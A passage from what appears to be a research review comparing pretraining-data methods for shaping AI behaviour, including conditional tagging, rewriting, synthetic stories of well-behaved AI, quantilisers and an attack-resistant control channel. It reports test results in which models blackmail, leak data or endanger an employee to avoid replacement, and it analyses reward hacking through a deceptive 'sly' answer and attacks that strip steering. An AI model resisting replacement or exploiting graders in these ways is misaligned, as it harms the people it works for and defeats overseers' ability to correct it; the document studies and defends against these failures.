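| Training text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues measured this after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, as in their tagging experiments. Before the fine-tuning, nearly all the models refused nearly everything because they had all received ordinary safety training. The table therefore compares how much safe behaviour the models kept after unrelated training, and gives little idea of how they would have differed without that fine-tuning.

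Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewriting, although the researchers describe it as the largest gain. They always added the ingredients in the same order, so the figures can't show what moral education would have done alone, or whether the refusals would have worked as well without the rewritten text.

If a whole document is rewritten to be safe, the model gets no practice at responding well to an unsafe beginning, and users will certainly supply some. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* by keeping the beginning as it was and rewriting only the next 128 tokens. In the invented story about the house, the agent would still see the leak and say that the roof is sound, but in the next sentence he might phone the couple to correct himself.

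Researchers at Meta tested rewriting on models with 1.4 billion parameters. An off-the-shelf language model refused to rewrite unsafe text, so they trained one for the job, rewarding it for copying safe passages exactly and for making unsafe ones safe. Training a new model on the rewritten continuations raised its average safety score from 85.2 to 96.7. By contrast, continuing to train an existing model on a more heavily filtered corpus barely changed its score, which went from 76.9 to 77.0.

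Those safety scores need some care, because text that makes little sense is rarely dangerous. The new models wrote very poor text, and rewriting the training text hardly improved it. Yet even the model trained on raw text scored higher for safety than the existing model, which was far more fluent. The full method produced better writing, but it also uses a judge to choose between the rewritten passage and the model's own attempt, so it is partly a form of reward optimisation.

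### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Deletion and rewriting both require developers to find the bad text first. Developers can skip that step by adding good text instead. Much of this work is based on the idea that a model prompted to act as an AI assistant draws on the text about AI in its training data. A lot of that text is science fiction about machines that deceive people, or research papers warning that they might.

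*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text without most discussion of AI, which meant removing about 9% of documents. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents to ordinary web text, making up about 1% of the training data. These documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

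The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one that would tempt an AI with its own goals. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or the model's own. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

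| Training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good stories worked much better than deleting bad ones, and the held-out results make it unlikely that the model had only memorised the answers. Deletion helped here, unlike in Maini's experiment, possibly because the questions ask how an AI would act and the deleted text was the main source of bad examples for that role. The good stories often describe the AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the right choice.

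Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent over many steps, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each model. The advantage persisted after later fine-tuning, when the rates were 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained with stories of good AI. But the safety examples in that fine-tuning were mostly about toxicity and dangerous requests, so the stories were compared with a rather weak alternative. The model trained on stories of bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, which fits the finding that bad text can make later correction easier.

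### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Examples of good behaviour are usually consistent with several motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using two model specs, which are documents describing how a model should behave. Both specs had the model prefer cheeses such as cream cheese to Brie, but one gave affordability as the reason and the other gave a liking for American things. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic articles discussing the first spec and another copy on articles discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

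The same procedure reduced serious misbehaviour. The researchers wrote a spec explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgement. They midtrained the models on articles about the spec, then trained them on simple conversations that followed it. The test put each model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

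| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to this result. On the newer model, the lead of the two combined over fine-tuning with written reasoning disappeared when the researchers used far more fine-tuning data, but both approaches were then near zero and the test could no longer distinguish them.

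The content of the spec mattered too. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm, which Qwen2.5-32B did 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced that to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the existing rules reduced it to 2%.

### What Anthropic does with Claude

Kutasov and colleagues describe a version of this approach that Anthropic uses on its commercial models. They suspected that Claude sometimes treated the blackmail test as the start of a drama and acted like the AIs in fiction it had been trained on. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained experimental models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and on fiction about AI systems that act in line with it. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although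 the stories were not about blackmail. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation.

The models learned the constitution less well when the researchers converted the documents into chats in which the assistant answers questions about its values. The researchers suggest that models have already learned to pick up facts from documents, but might learn from such chats that the assistant makes things up about itself.

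The kind of example also mattered. Transcripts that only showed Claude resisting temptation left the misbehaviour rate at 15%. When the transcripts also showed Claude reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A much smaller set of 3 million tokens did equally well. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself is never tempted. The results depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

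Anthropic's documents describe good conduct. The method doesn't tag passages of bad conduct or give the developer a token to block. The method's success is evidence that training text can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't show whether control tokens would work on a model like Claude. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack during RL that encourages it.

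### What these methods give up

Deleting text removes the model's knowledge of what was in it. That is the aim with weapons biology, but deleting examples of deception could make a chatbot less able to help a house buyer spot a misleading answer from an estate agent. Rewriting text keeps most of the facts but loses the original voices, which a historian or novelist may need. Adding good examples removes nothing, so it affects the model's knowledge least.

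Removing, rewriting and adding training text each build a single policy into the model's weights. Without tags to switch between behaviours, the developer can vary that policy only through instructions or further training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest partly making up for missing knowledge by letting trusted users' sessions search a database of the deleted material. An advantage of having no switch is that nobody can steal one or set it wrongly.

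These methods also provide no tag whose probability could serve as a warning. A developer could instead train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Sam and colleagues found that probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when rewritten text and refusals were added earlier in pretraining, especially if the text was also tagged. Deleting toxic text probably makes probes less reliable, since models trained on less of it are worse at recognising it.

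## Does learning from labels escape reward hacking?

Roger Dearnaley, who proposed separate tags for deceit, anger and other behaviours in 2023, argued in 2025 that labels largely avoid reward hacking. In his essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, he describes RL as a search for the rater's errors and argues that training on fixed text involves no such search. He thinks a rater without exploitable flaws would have to be much smarter than the learner, and nobody has such a rater for a frontier model.

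In next-token training, the model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the text and the labels, so fooling the classifier does not reduce the loss. Dearnaley adds that the classifier should sort text into only two classes, good enough and not good enough. The model then draws on everything in the good class and is not trained to seek the highest scores, where errors are most likely.

He doesn't expect perfect behaviour from this. He suggests that even AIs with 90% reliable judgement could check one another, for example by majority vote. If three such models made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But models trained on the same labels will share the classifier's blind spots, so voting helps least with the errors those blind spots cause.

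### What a label does to the probabilities

In a perfectly trained model, as Bayes' rule showed earlier, the good label multiplies the starting probability of an output $x$ by $P(\text{good}\mid x)/P(\text{good})$. The optimum of RL with a KL penalty multiplies it by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. If we choose the reward $r(x)=\log P(\text{good}\mid x)$ and set $\beta=1$, the multiplier becomes $P(\text{good}\mid x)$, and

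$$Z=\sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)=P(\text{good})$$

The two formulas are then identical. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes RL with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the log-likelihood of the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to stronger evidence. With this reward, setting $\beta=1/k$ gives the same result as conditioning on $k$ independent good verdicts, because the multiplier becomes $P(\text{good}\mid x)^k$.

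With a single yes-or-no label, no output can become more than $1/P(\text{good})$ times as likely as before, because $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ can't exceed 1. This limit is 1.64 if 61% of outputs count as good, and 20 if only 5% do, as with the toxicity threshold in the 2023 comparison. An ordinary reward has no such limit, because $e^{r/\beta}$ can be enormous for a single badly overrated output.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Dearnaley's argument combines a claim about each. Asking for "good enough" is a choice of target and training on fixed text is a method of approximating it, so a developer can do either without the other.

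Even when supervised training and RL have the same target distribution, the choice between them matters, because no real model matches the target exactly. Supervised training measures the mismatch on text from the target, so it penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in that text. RL measures it on the model's own outputs. As a result, an imperfect model tends to spread its probability too widely under supervised training and to concentrate on part of the target under RL.

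### A sly output

Suppose a model gives an honest answer to a question 60% of the time, a plainly bad answer 39% of the time and a misleading answer 1% of the time. The misleading answer is so convincing that the reward model scores it 1.5, compared with 1 for the honest answer and 0 for the plainly bad one.

With $\beta=0.1$, the three multipliers before rescaling are $e^{10}$ (about 22,000), 1 and $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million). Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 13,216 for honest, 0.39 for plainly bad and 32,690 for sly, so the sly answer gets 71% of the total. The table compares this result with other settings and with conditioning on a minimum reward.

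| Method | Honest | Plainly bad | Sly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Optimise, β = 1 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.82 |
| Optimise, β = 0.325 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 1.01 |
| Optimise, β = 0.1 | 29% | under 0.01% | 71% | 1.36 |
| Condition on a reward of at least 1 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.01 |
| Condition on a reward of at least 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.50 |

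Optimising at $\beta=0.325$ and conditioning on at least 1 produce the same average reward, so a developer who saw only the reward would think them equally good. But the optimised model gives the sly answer more than four times as often as the conditioned model. In this example, learning from labels does better than optimising the reward for the same measured improvement, as Dearnaley would expect.

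The last row shows that the labels themselves provide little protection. If the developer asks for a reward of at least 1.5, only the sly answer qualifies, and the model gives it every time. Conditioning is safer than optimising here only because rewards of 1 and 1.5 both meet the modest threshold.

An RL developer can do the same by capping the reward at 1. With the cap and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is 98.4% honest and 1.6% sly, almost exactly the result of conditioning. Without the KL penalty, the honest and sly answers would get the same score under the capped objective, and training could settle on either.

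How strict a threshold can safely be depends on where the classifier's errors fall in its range of scores. Suppose 1% of the training text is sly and all of it passes even a strict threshold. Sly text then makes up 1.6% of the good class if the threshold passes 61% of the text, and 20% if it passes only 5%. Raising the threshold doesn't increase the sly share if errors are no more common among the top scores than elsewhere, but work on overoptimisation suggests that they often are, at least in text unlike the reward model's training data.

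Rewards for avoiding a behaviour usually have a natural maximum, which is an advantage. Korbak and colleagues used minus the probability of toxicity as their reward, so no text could score above zero. A sarcastic insult that the classifier missed could score as high as a polite sentence but hardly higher. A reward for being helpful or persuasive has no obvious maximum, so a deceptive answer could score far higher than an honest one. Even so, the toxicity threshold in the 2023 study was very strict, and differences between texts with toxicity probabilities near 0.05% probably reflect their subject and style more than how toxic they are.

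### Quantilisers

Researchers studied this kind of limited optimisation before anyone used it on language models. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks possible actions by a utility function and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of them. The fraction is measured by how often a trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), quotes her example of what can go wrong without such a limit: a machine told only to maximise its winnings on the stock market would have no reason to avoid causing a crash.

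When $q=1$, the quantiliser simply imitates its source. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser. Conditioning a language model on a score in the top 5% is the same calculation with $q=0.05$, and it has the same guarantee. If $C(x)$ is a harm that the score ignores, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[C]$$

since no output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If the source commits some serious deception once in 10,000 replies, the quantiliser commits it at most once in 500. This holds however badly the score misjudges deception, and it doesn't require anyone to know where the errors are.

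Taylor also proved that this method is optimal under such a limit. As *when to use quantilization* explains, if no action may become more than $t$ times as likely, the highest utility comes from multiplying the probabilities of the top actions by $t$ and removing the rest. KL-penalised RL is optimal under a limit on KL divergence instead. In the three-answer example, optimising at $\beta=0.325$ moved the model a KL distance of 0.43, compared with 0.49 for conditioning on a reward of at least 1, yet the optimised model gave the sly answer more often. A rare output can therefore become much more likely even when the KL divergence is small, which is what a developer worried about hidden flaws wants to prevent.

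The guarantee has two weaknesses for language models. First, it limits only how much more likely a piece of text becomes than it was in the source, and web text is a far less trustworthy source than a careful human demonstrator. Second, the limit applies separately to each label. If the software supplies a good token before each of ten sentences, and each token can multiply a sentence's probability by up to 1.64, the probability of the whole reply could rise by a factor of up to 140. With a limit of 20 per sentence, the combined limit is too large to be useful. A developer who wants the same limit to hold for a whole reply would have to label whole replies.

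### Rare successes and lucky ones

The limit on bad outputs also applies to good ones. If a model gives a candid answer one time in a thousand, a label given to 5% of outputs can raise this to at most one time in fifty. Research on decision transformers and similar systems shows that this can be a serious drawback.

These systems choose actions to match a requested total reward, called the return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analysed them in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The ideal policy has the form derived above, with the requested return in place of the good label. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reweighting for several returns at once, so a developer could request, for example, a high reward and a low safety cost.

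Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that such a policy falls short of the return requested by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is how often the requested return occurs in the data, and $\epsilon$ is the chance at each step that the outcome departs from the usual one. The proof assumes that the system lowers its target as it collects rewards. If there are 10 steps with a maximum reward of 1 each, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and half the records reach the target, the shortfall is at most 0.4. If one record in a hundred reaches it, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the maximum possible return and so guarantees nothing.

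The $1/\alpha$ appears because asking for a rare high return partly selects for luck. In one of their examples, a safe action always returns slightly less than 1, and a risky one usually returns nothing but occasionally returns exactly 1. Suppose the safe action returns 0.99 and the risky one has a 1% chance of returning 1. A system asked for a return of 1 always chooses the risky action, because only that action has ever produced a 1, and its average return is 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would have avoided the problem, which is another reason to ask for a return that is good enough rather than the highest possible.

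A lower target doesn't always help. Suppose the people in the records chose a good action 10% of the time, and it succeeded 90% of the time. They chose a bad action the other 90% of the time, and it succeeded 10% of the time. Successes with each action then make up 9% of the records, so a system asked to succeed picks the two actions equally often and succeeds half the time, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

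A classifier that labels replies from their text avoids much of this problem, because it usually gives the same passage the same label. The problem remains when labels depend on what happened afterwards. For example, if replies from an estate agent's chatbot are labelled good whenever the buyers never complain, some replies that concealed a leak will be labelled good because the buyers sold the house before rain exposed it.

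Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a task with no randomness in which the number of attempts needed to find a useful record could grow exponentially with the number of steps. The system learned from whole records and could not, in general, combine the good beginning of one with the good ending of another. In most of their tests on simulated robots, methods that estimate the value of individual actions did better than conditioning. Conditioning did well when the data were already good, as with human demonstrations of manipulating a pen. These are small control tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well tags would work on a large language model. But the results make it hard to argue that labels can replace RL without losing performance.

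### Labelling the model's own outputs

A developer can recover some of the lost performance by repeating the process. In each round, the model writes new text, a classifier labels it, and the model trains on the labelled text. In one version, expert iteration, the model trains only on the outputs that pass. Each training step is ordinary supervised learning, but the classifier's earlier labels now affect the text it scores next, as in online RL.

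Suppose the developer of the three-answer model repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring fifth of its outputs and trains the next model on them. In the first round, this fifth contains all the sly answers, which are 1% of all outputs, and honest answers amounting to another 19%. The next model therefore gives sly answers 5% of the time, and the one after that 25%. In the third round, sly answers fill the top fifth, so the resulting model gives only sly answers. Each round can multiply an answer's frequency by at most 5, but three rounds can multiply it by up to 125.

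A fixed threshold is much safer. If the developer keeps every answer with a reward of at least 1, the sly share rises to 1.6% in the first round and stays there, because every answer the model writes then passes. Random errors in the labels would slowly undo this protection. If honest answers passed 90% of the time and sly ones always passed, sly answers would outnumber honest ones after about 39 rounds. In the ideal case, $k$ rounds multiply each output's probability by $P(\text{good}\mid x)^k$, which has the same effect as KL-penalised RL with $\beta=1/k$.

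In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used this kind of loop to make GPT-2 less toxic. The model wrote continuations to 85,000 prompts, and a commercial toxicity classifier scored them. The researchers sorted all the text collected so far into five equal groups by score and gave each group its own control token. They trained the model on all five groups with a KL penalty, then used the token for the least toxic group to generate the next batch. Keeping old samples and applying the KL penalty should make the loop exploit classifier errors more slowly than calculated above.

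At least one of 25 sampled continuations was toxic for 52% of test prompts with the original GPT-2, and for 3.5% after training. When all the training samples came from the original model instead of the updated one, the rate was 18.3% on a validation set, compared with 3.5% for the full method on the same set. Training on labelled samples from a fixed model therefore seems to provide much of the improvement, and sampling from the updated model seems to reduce the rate about fivefold further.

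Other variations also matched the theory's predictions. Dividing the text into more groups made the best group more selective, which lowered toxicity but moved the model further from GPT-2. More frequent sampling lowered toxicity for the same amount of training. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group, toxicity fell further, but the text became less fluent and much more repetitive. This supports keeping the bad examples under their own tokens.

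The study also compared tags with PPO, the RL algorithm most often used for RLHF at the time, using the same classifier as the reward. PPO produced a toxic continuation for 4.4% of prompts, and Quark for 3.5%. Human judges who compared pairs of texts saw a less clear difference in toxicity. On the main test set, they found Quark's text less toxic in 12% of pairs and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On a second set of prompts, from creative writing, the figures were 15% for Quark and 8% for PPO. The judges also found Quark's text more fluent and more relevant, which may be a better reason to prefer it than the difference in toxicity.

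The comparison provides little evidence about reward hacking, because both methods trained the model on its own scored outputs. Lu and colleagues also did not continue training to see whether human ratings would eventually fall while the classifier's scores improved.

A fixed corpus may also contain text shaped by earlier optimisation. For example, other language models wrote many of the fine-tuning answers for Olmo 3, and web pages now include a lot of AI-written text. If a model that wrote some of this text had learned to exploit a grader, its sly answers would be in the corpus before the developer applied any labels. If the source in our example were the model optimised at $\beta=0.1$, conditioning on a reward of at least 1 would leave the sly answer with a probability of 71%.

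### Would both methods teach the same faults?

Seth Herd, commenting on Dearnaley's essay, doubts that the choice between supervised learning and RL matters much when both serve the same purpose. He expects a dataset of actions that people like to resemble the outputs that RLHF favours, so if human raters prefer flattery, either method would produce a model that flatters. He remembered a technical post arguing that the two methods are equivalent in important ways, but couldn't find it.

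The formulas support Herd on the direction of the error and Dearnaley on its size. Suppose 20% of replies are flattering and 80% are frank, and raters call 90% of the flattering replies good but only 60% of the frank ones. Conditioning on a good label raises flattery from 20% to 27%. RL raises it to 94% if the reward is the logarithm of the same approval rates and $\beta=0.1$. The labels contain the same bias in both cases, but RL amplifies it much more at this $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, RL would also raise flattery only to 27%.

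These figures assume that the model learns exactly what the labels record. Herd's concern also covers what the model learns to do in new situations. A model could learn from the labels that good replies are those that please people, and act on that in cases the training text never covered. Neither formula rules this out, because both describe only outputs and prompts whose probabilities are known.

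Dearnaley promised Herd a full reply, but the closest thing to one in the discussion is his answer to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argued that very capable AI may require RL. Dearnaley suggests taking the rater from any RL scheme, turning it into a classifier for good-enough behaviour, and using it to label examples of the kind of behaviour the developer wants. He claims that a model pretrained on the labelled examples and conditioned on the good label would be "functionally equivalent" to the RL-trained one, but easier to predict from its training data. In another reply he describes his approach as roughly offline RL with a satisficing rater, which accepts any behaviour that is good enough. He thereby concedes a good deal to Herd, because on this description the protection comes from the threshold and the fixed data.

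Training on fixed data does not by itself prevent reward hacking. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and its models still wrote worse summaries when Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues optimised too far. DPO keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, whereas conditional training stops changing the model once it predicts the labelled text correctly. This difference favours Dearnaley's method, but it comes from the training objective and would apply equally to text that the model wrote itself.

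Byrnes objects that some tasks have no existing examples to learn from. His example is an AI that invents a new kind of business and builds it into a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue. No existing corpus can contain the plan, because it has to be unlike anything tried before. Dearnaley replies that RL would need an accurate simulation of the company, its customers and its competitors, which is also impractical. He expects developers to first train AIs to advise executives and collect data from their work. He also accepts that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman skill at Go through RL alone, and he allows an exception to his claim if only RL can generate the examples. In that case, labelling wouldn't remove the optimisation, which would have happened before the examples were labelled.

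Another reader thinks Dearnaley makes RL sound too much like a deliberate search. RL reinforces good behaviour that the model has already produced. By default the model has no access to the reward and does not plan to maximise it, so a flaw in the rater does no harm until an output happens to exploit it. This is reassuring about exploits that would appear once in a trillion answers, but less so about our sly answer, which would appear about a hundred times in the first 10,000.

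The same reader disputes the claim that a model's behaviour follows the proportions in its training text. A small amount of poisoned data can have a disproportionate effect, and instructing a model to act as a capable assistant already moves its behaviour some way from ordinary web text. Dearnaley agrees that the match is only approximate and asks for evidence about poisoning. He advises avoiding prompts unlike the training data, but a developer with millions of users can't control what those users type.

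*Foom & Doom 2* gives a reason to think the methods really do differ. When a pretrained language model produces skilful text, it is nearly always because a person would have written something similar in that situation, whereas an agent built around RL produces it because of a plan and, ultimately, the rewards that shaped that plan. The first explanation still holds under conditional training, since the good label selects among things people wrote. Current assistants have been through both pretraining and RL, so neither explanation is complete for them.

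### An experiment that would settle it

None of the published comparisons isolates the effect of labels. The 2023 study used the same classifier to label the text and judge the results, and it included no online RL. It included reward-weighted regression, but the reward could not exceed zero, so there were no extreme scores to exploit. Maini and colleagues tested tags on public sets of harmful requests but, as Dearnaley acknowledges, also did not compare tagging with RL. Quark included an RL comparison and human judges, but it did not test a version of PPO trained on fixed text or try to optimise until quality fell.

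A better experiment would fit one classifier to one set of human labels and use it for every method, all starting from the same model. It would need at least four versions:

- conditional training on fixed text
- conditional training repeated on the model's own outputs
- RL with the full reward
- RL with the reward capped at the threshold used for the tags

The researchers would vary the threshold and $\beta$ until the methods reached the same improvement according to the classifier. Matching them by KL divergence or computing power would be misleading, because the methods move different distances from the original model to achieve the same gain. Judges who did not do the labelling would then rate the outputs. Human judges would be best, though a much stronger model could help rate a large number of outputs. The researchers could also plant a known flaw, such as a classifier that passes any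 reply that ends with a compliment, and count how often each method exploited it.

If Dearnaley is right about fixed text, the first version should get better ratings than the other three at every level of measured improvement. If the advantage comes from the threshold, capped RL should get about the same ratings as the first version, and only RL with the full reward should show the familiar fall in quality. If Herd is right that the methods teach the same faults, all four versions should exploit the planted flaw at similar rates once their classifier scores match. The result would depend on a model capable enough to write subtly deceptive answers and judges capable enough to recognise them.

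## Does the model tie the behaviour to the tag, and does the control hold?

Conditional training works only if the model learns to associate a behaviour with its tag, and follows the tag even when the surrounding text suggests the opposite behaviour. Some cues in that text can affect the model's predictions more than a single tag token does.

### How context can outweigh a tag

The earlier classifier catches nine lies in ten with no false alarms. With it, if honest sentences and lies are equally likely to come next, about 9% of the sentences after a good token are still lies. Now suppose that each lie in the prompt doubles the odds that the next sentence is a lie. After seven lies, the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of another. The good token divides those odds by ten, to 12.8 to 1, so about 93% of the sentences after it are lies. Because the token reduces the odds by a fixed factor and each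 lie in the prompt doubles them, enough lies will outweigh the token.

Even a perfectly trained model would behave this way, because it would accurately reproduce the labelled text. A better classifier that missed only one lie in a thousand would reduce the figure from 93% to 11%.

A real model may also rely on the tag less than it should. Castillo and colleagues worked out how much a model can lower its training loss by reading labels. If $Y$ is the next segment of text, $C$ the context and $F$ the labels, the most it can gain is

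$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,F)=I(Y;F\mid C)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty and $I$ is the information that the labels add to the context. A good-or-bad tag can add at most one bit per segment, and only if the context leaves both labels equally likely. If the context already predicts the label with 99% confidence, the tag adds at most 0.08 bits. Bad sentences usually follow other bad sentences, so training gives the model little reason to read the tag in such passages, and few examples of the tag and the context disagreeing.

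Researchers use the term context momentum for a conflict between the most likely next token and the one the developer wants. Castillo and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found it was a major factor in a successful jailbreak of a Claude 3.5 model. In the 2023 tests of conditional training, a prompt containing email addresses overrode the good token in much the same way.

### A control channel that text cannot write to

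Ordinary control tokens are in the same input sequence as the user's words, so the model has to weigh one against the other. Castillo and colleagues give their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, a second network, an encoder that reads only control signals. The main network reads the encoder's output at every layer but cannot change that output through anything it computes from the text.

The control signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers took 65,536 features from an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 3. A language model reviewed them and kept 16,261 that seemed consistent and meaningful. The researchers checked 150 of the features by hand and agreed with about 80% of the language model's decisions. They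 then merged similar features and chose the groups that best covered the corpus, which left 844 control units.

The researchers labelled the training text by dividing it into segments of roughly 100 to 250 tokens and recording which units were active in each one. The encoder received up to 48 active units and up to 48 inactive ones, and the main network learned to predict the segment with this information. They also made the context less reliable by cutting documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and attaching continuations from elsewhere. At those points, the control signal was often the only clue to what came next. In a test on smaller models, this splicing improved steering by 12% but did not clearly improve resistance to attack.

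The model also learns to predict the units for the next segment, so it can write without anyone supplying them. To steer it, the developer mixes these predictions with the units for a chosen concept. At full strength, the developer's units replace the predictions.

### How well the steering survived attack

Castillo and colleagues tested steering towards 100 concepts, such as "rental services" or "loans and mortgages", while the model answered unrelated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it included the concept, and gave separate scores for fluency and for answering the question. Replies without steering scored about 0.3 for the concept.

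Mancelle-3B scored 1.31. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, two openly available models trained on at least 20 times as much text, scored 1.19 and 1.21 when given the concept as an instruction in the prompt. These differences are within the noise. The closest match in size and training was Pythia-2.8B, which the researchers fine-tuned into an assistant. It scored 0.45 with an instruction and 0.89 with separate fine-tuning for each concept. Adding a steering vector to its activations raised the score to 1.11 but made its replies unreadable, lowering fluency to 0.03 out of 2.

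The researchers then attacked 50 of the concepts by adding text or artificial inputs to the user's request, trying to remove each concept without spoiling the reply. The table shows the scores before and after two attacks, and the number of concepts removed by an attacker trained with RL. It counts only concepts that the steering clearly produced before the attacks.

| Model and method | Score before attack | After a search for counter-prompts | Concepts removed by the RL attacker | After optimised artificial inputs |
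|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.33 | 1.23 | 2 of 37 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, trained to follow a steering instruction | 1.66 | 1.41 | 21 of 47 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, trained to follow a list of control units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 11 of 33 | 0.44 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned for each concept | 0.84 | 0.59 | 6 of 24 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction | 1.24 | 0.32 | 37 of 39 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction | 1.22 | 0.24 | 36 of 38 | 0.41 |

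The counter-prompts removed nearly all the effect of an ordinary instruction, and the replies became slightly more fluent. Mancelle-3B kept most of the effect under all three attacks.

Of the models in the table, Pythia with a list of control units comes closest to tagging. It received labels as text in its prompt and resisted the counter-prompts much better than the models with ordinary instructions. But it learned those labels only during fine-tuning, whereas Mancelle-3B learned its control units during pretraining and received them through a separate channel. We can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more. None of the models was pretrained with control tokens in the text, so we still don't know how much the separate channel improves on the 2023 method.

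A smaller version with 412 million parameters allowed a closer comparison with a model of almost the same size, trained on the same documents but without a control channel. After the attacks, the version with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the other model scored at most 0.83. But the other model started with a much lower score and kept a similar proportion of it.

### Where the control channel falls short

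The channel protects against people who can change only the input. Anyone with the weights can also change the model's internal computations, and this weakened the control in two tests. Mancelle-3B looks up extra vectors for each input token and adds them inside 14 of its layers. When the researchers let an attacker choose those vectors freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. In the other test, they subtracted the concept's direction from the model's activations. This removed up to 39% of Mancelle-3B's concept score while keeping at least 80% of its fluency, compared with 11% for Qwen with an ordinary instruction.

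Steering was also weak unless the developer used nearly full strength. At half strength the concept score was 0.37, hardly more than without steering. The attack tests all used full strength, which fixes the control units for the reply in advance. At lower strengths, part of the signal comes from the model's own predictions, which depend on the text, so a user might influence the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect an attacker would need access to the weights to exploit it.

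The model is less capable than its competitors. Its fluency score was 0.97, compared with 1.57 for Qwen with an instruction. It also did slightly worse than Pythia on a test of general knowledge, which the researchers attribute to training on the same text nearly ten times. Repetition can't easily explain the smaller version's results, because its comparison models trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. The smaller version solved 2 of 164 programming problems, while the model of equal size solved 17. A model with the same main network but no encoder solved 18 with only 286 million parameters. These models are tiny, but the gap suggests that the current design reduces capability.

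The researchers estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would also take a lot of computing power, about half as much as pretraining.

The attacks only tried to remove concepts the developer wanted, so they don't show whether an attacker could bring back a behaviour the developer had suppressed. This is the biggest gap for a developer who wants to prevent a behaviour. Without an attacker, reversing the signal for a concept suppressed it with less loss of fluency than the other methods. But when a sentence described what the model should avoid, the system picked out units related to that concept and made the concept more prominent. A developer who typed "avoid deceiving the user" might therefore get more deceit, if the units included a reliable one for deceit.

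### Can a label absorb a behaviour?

Tagging also depends on the model learning a behaviour only under its tag, without becoming more likely to show it elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model with a prompt that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025, and Anthropic has used it against the effects of reward hacking.

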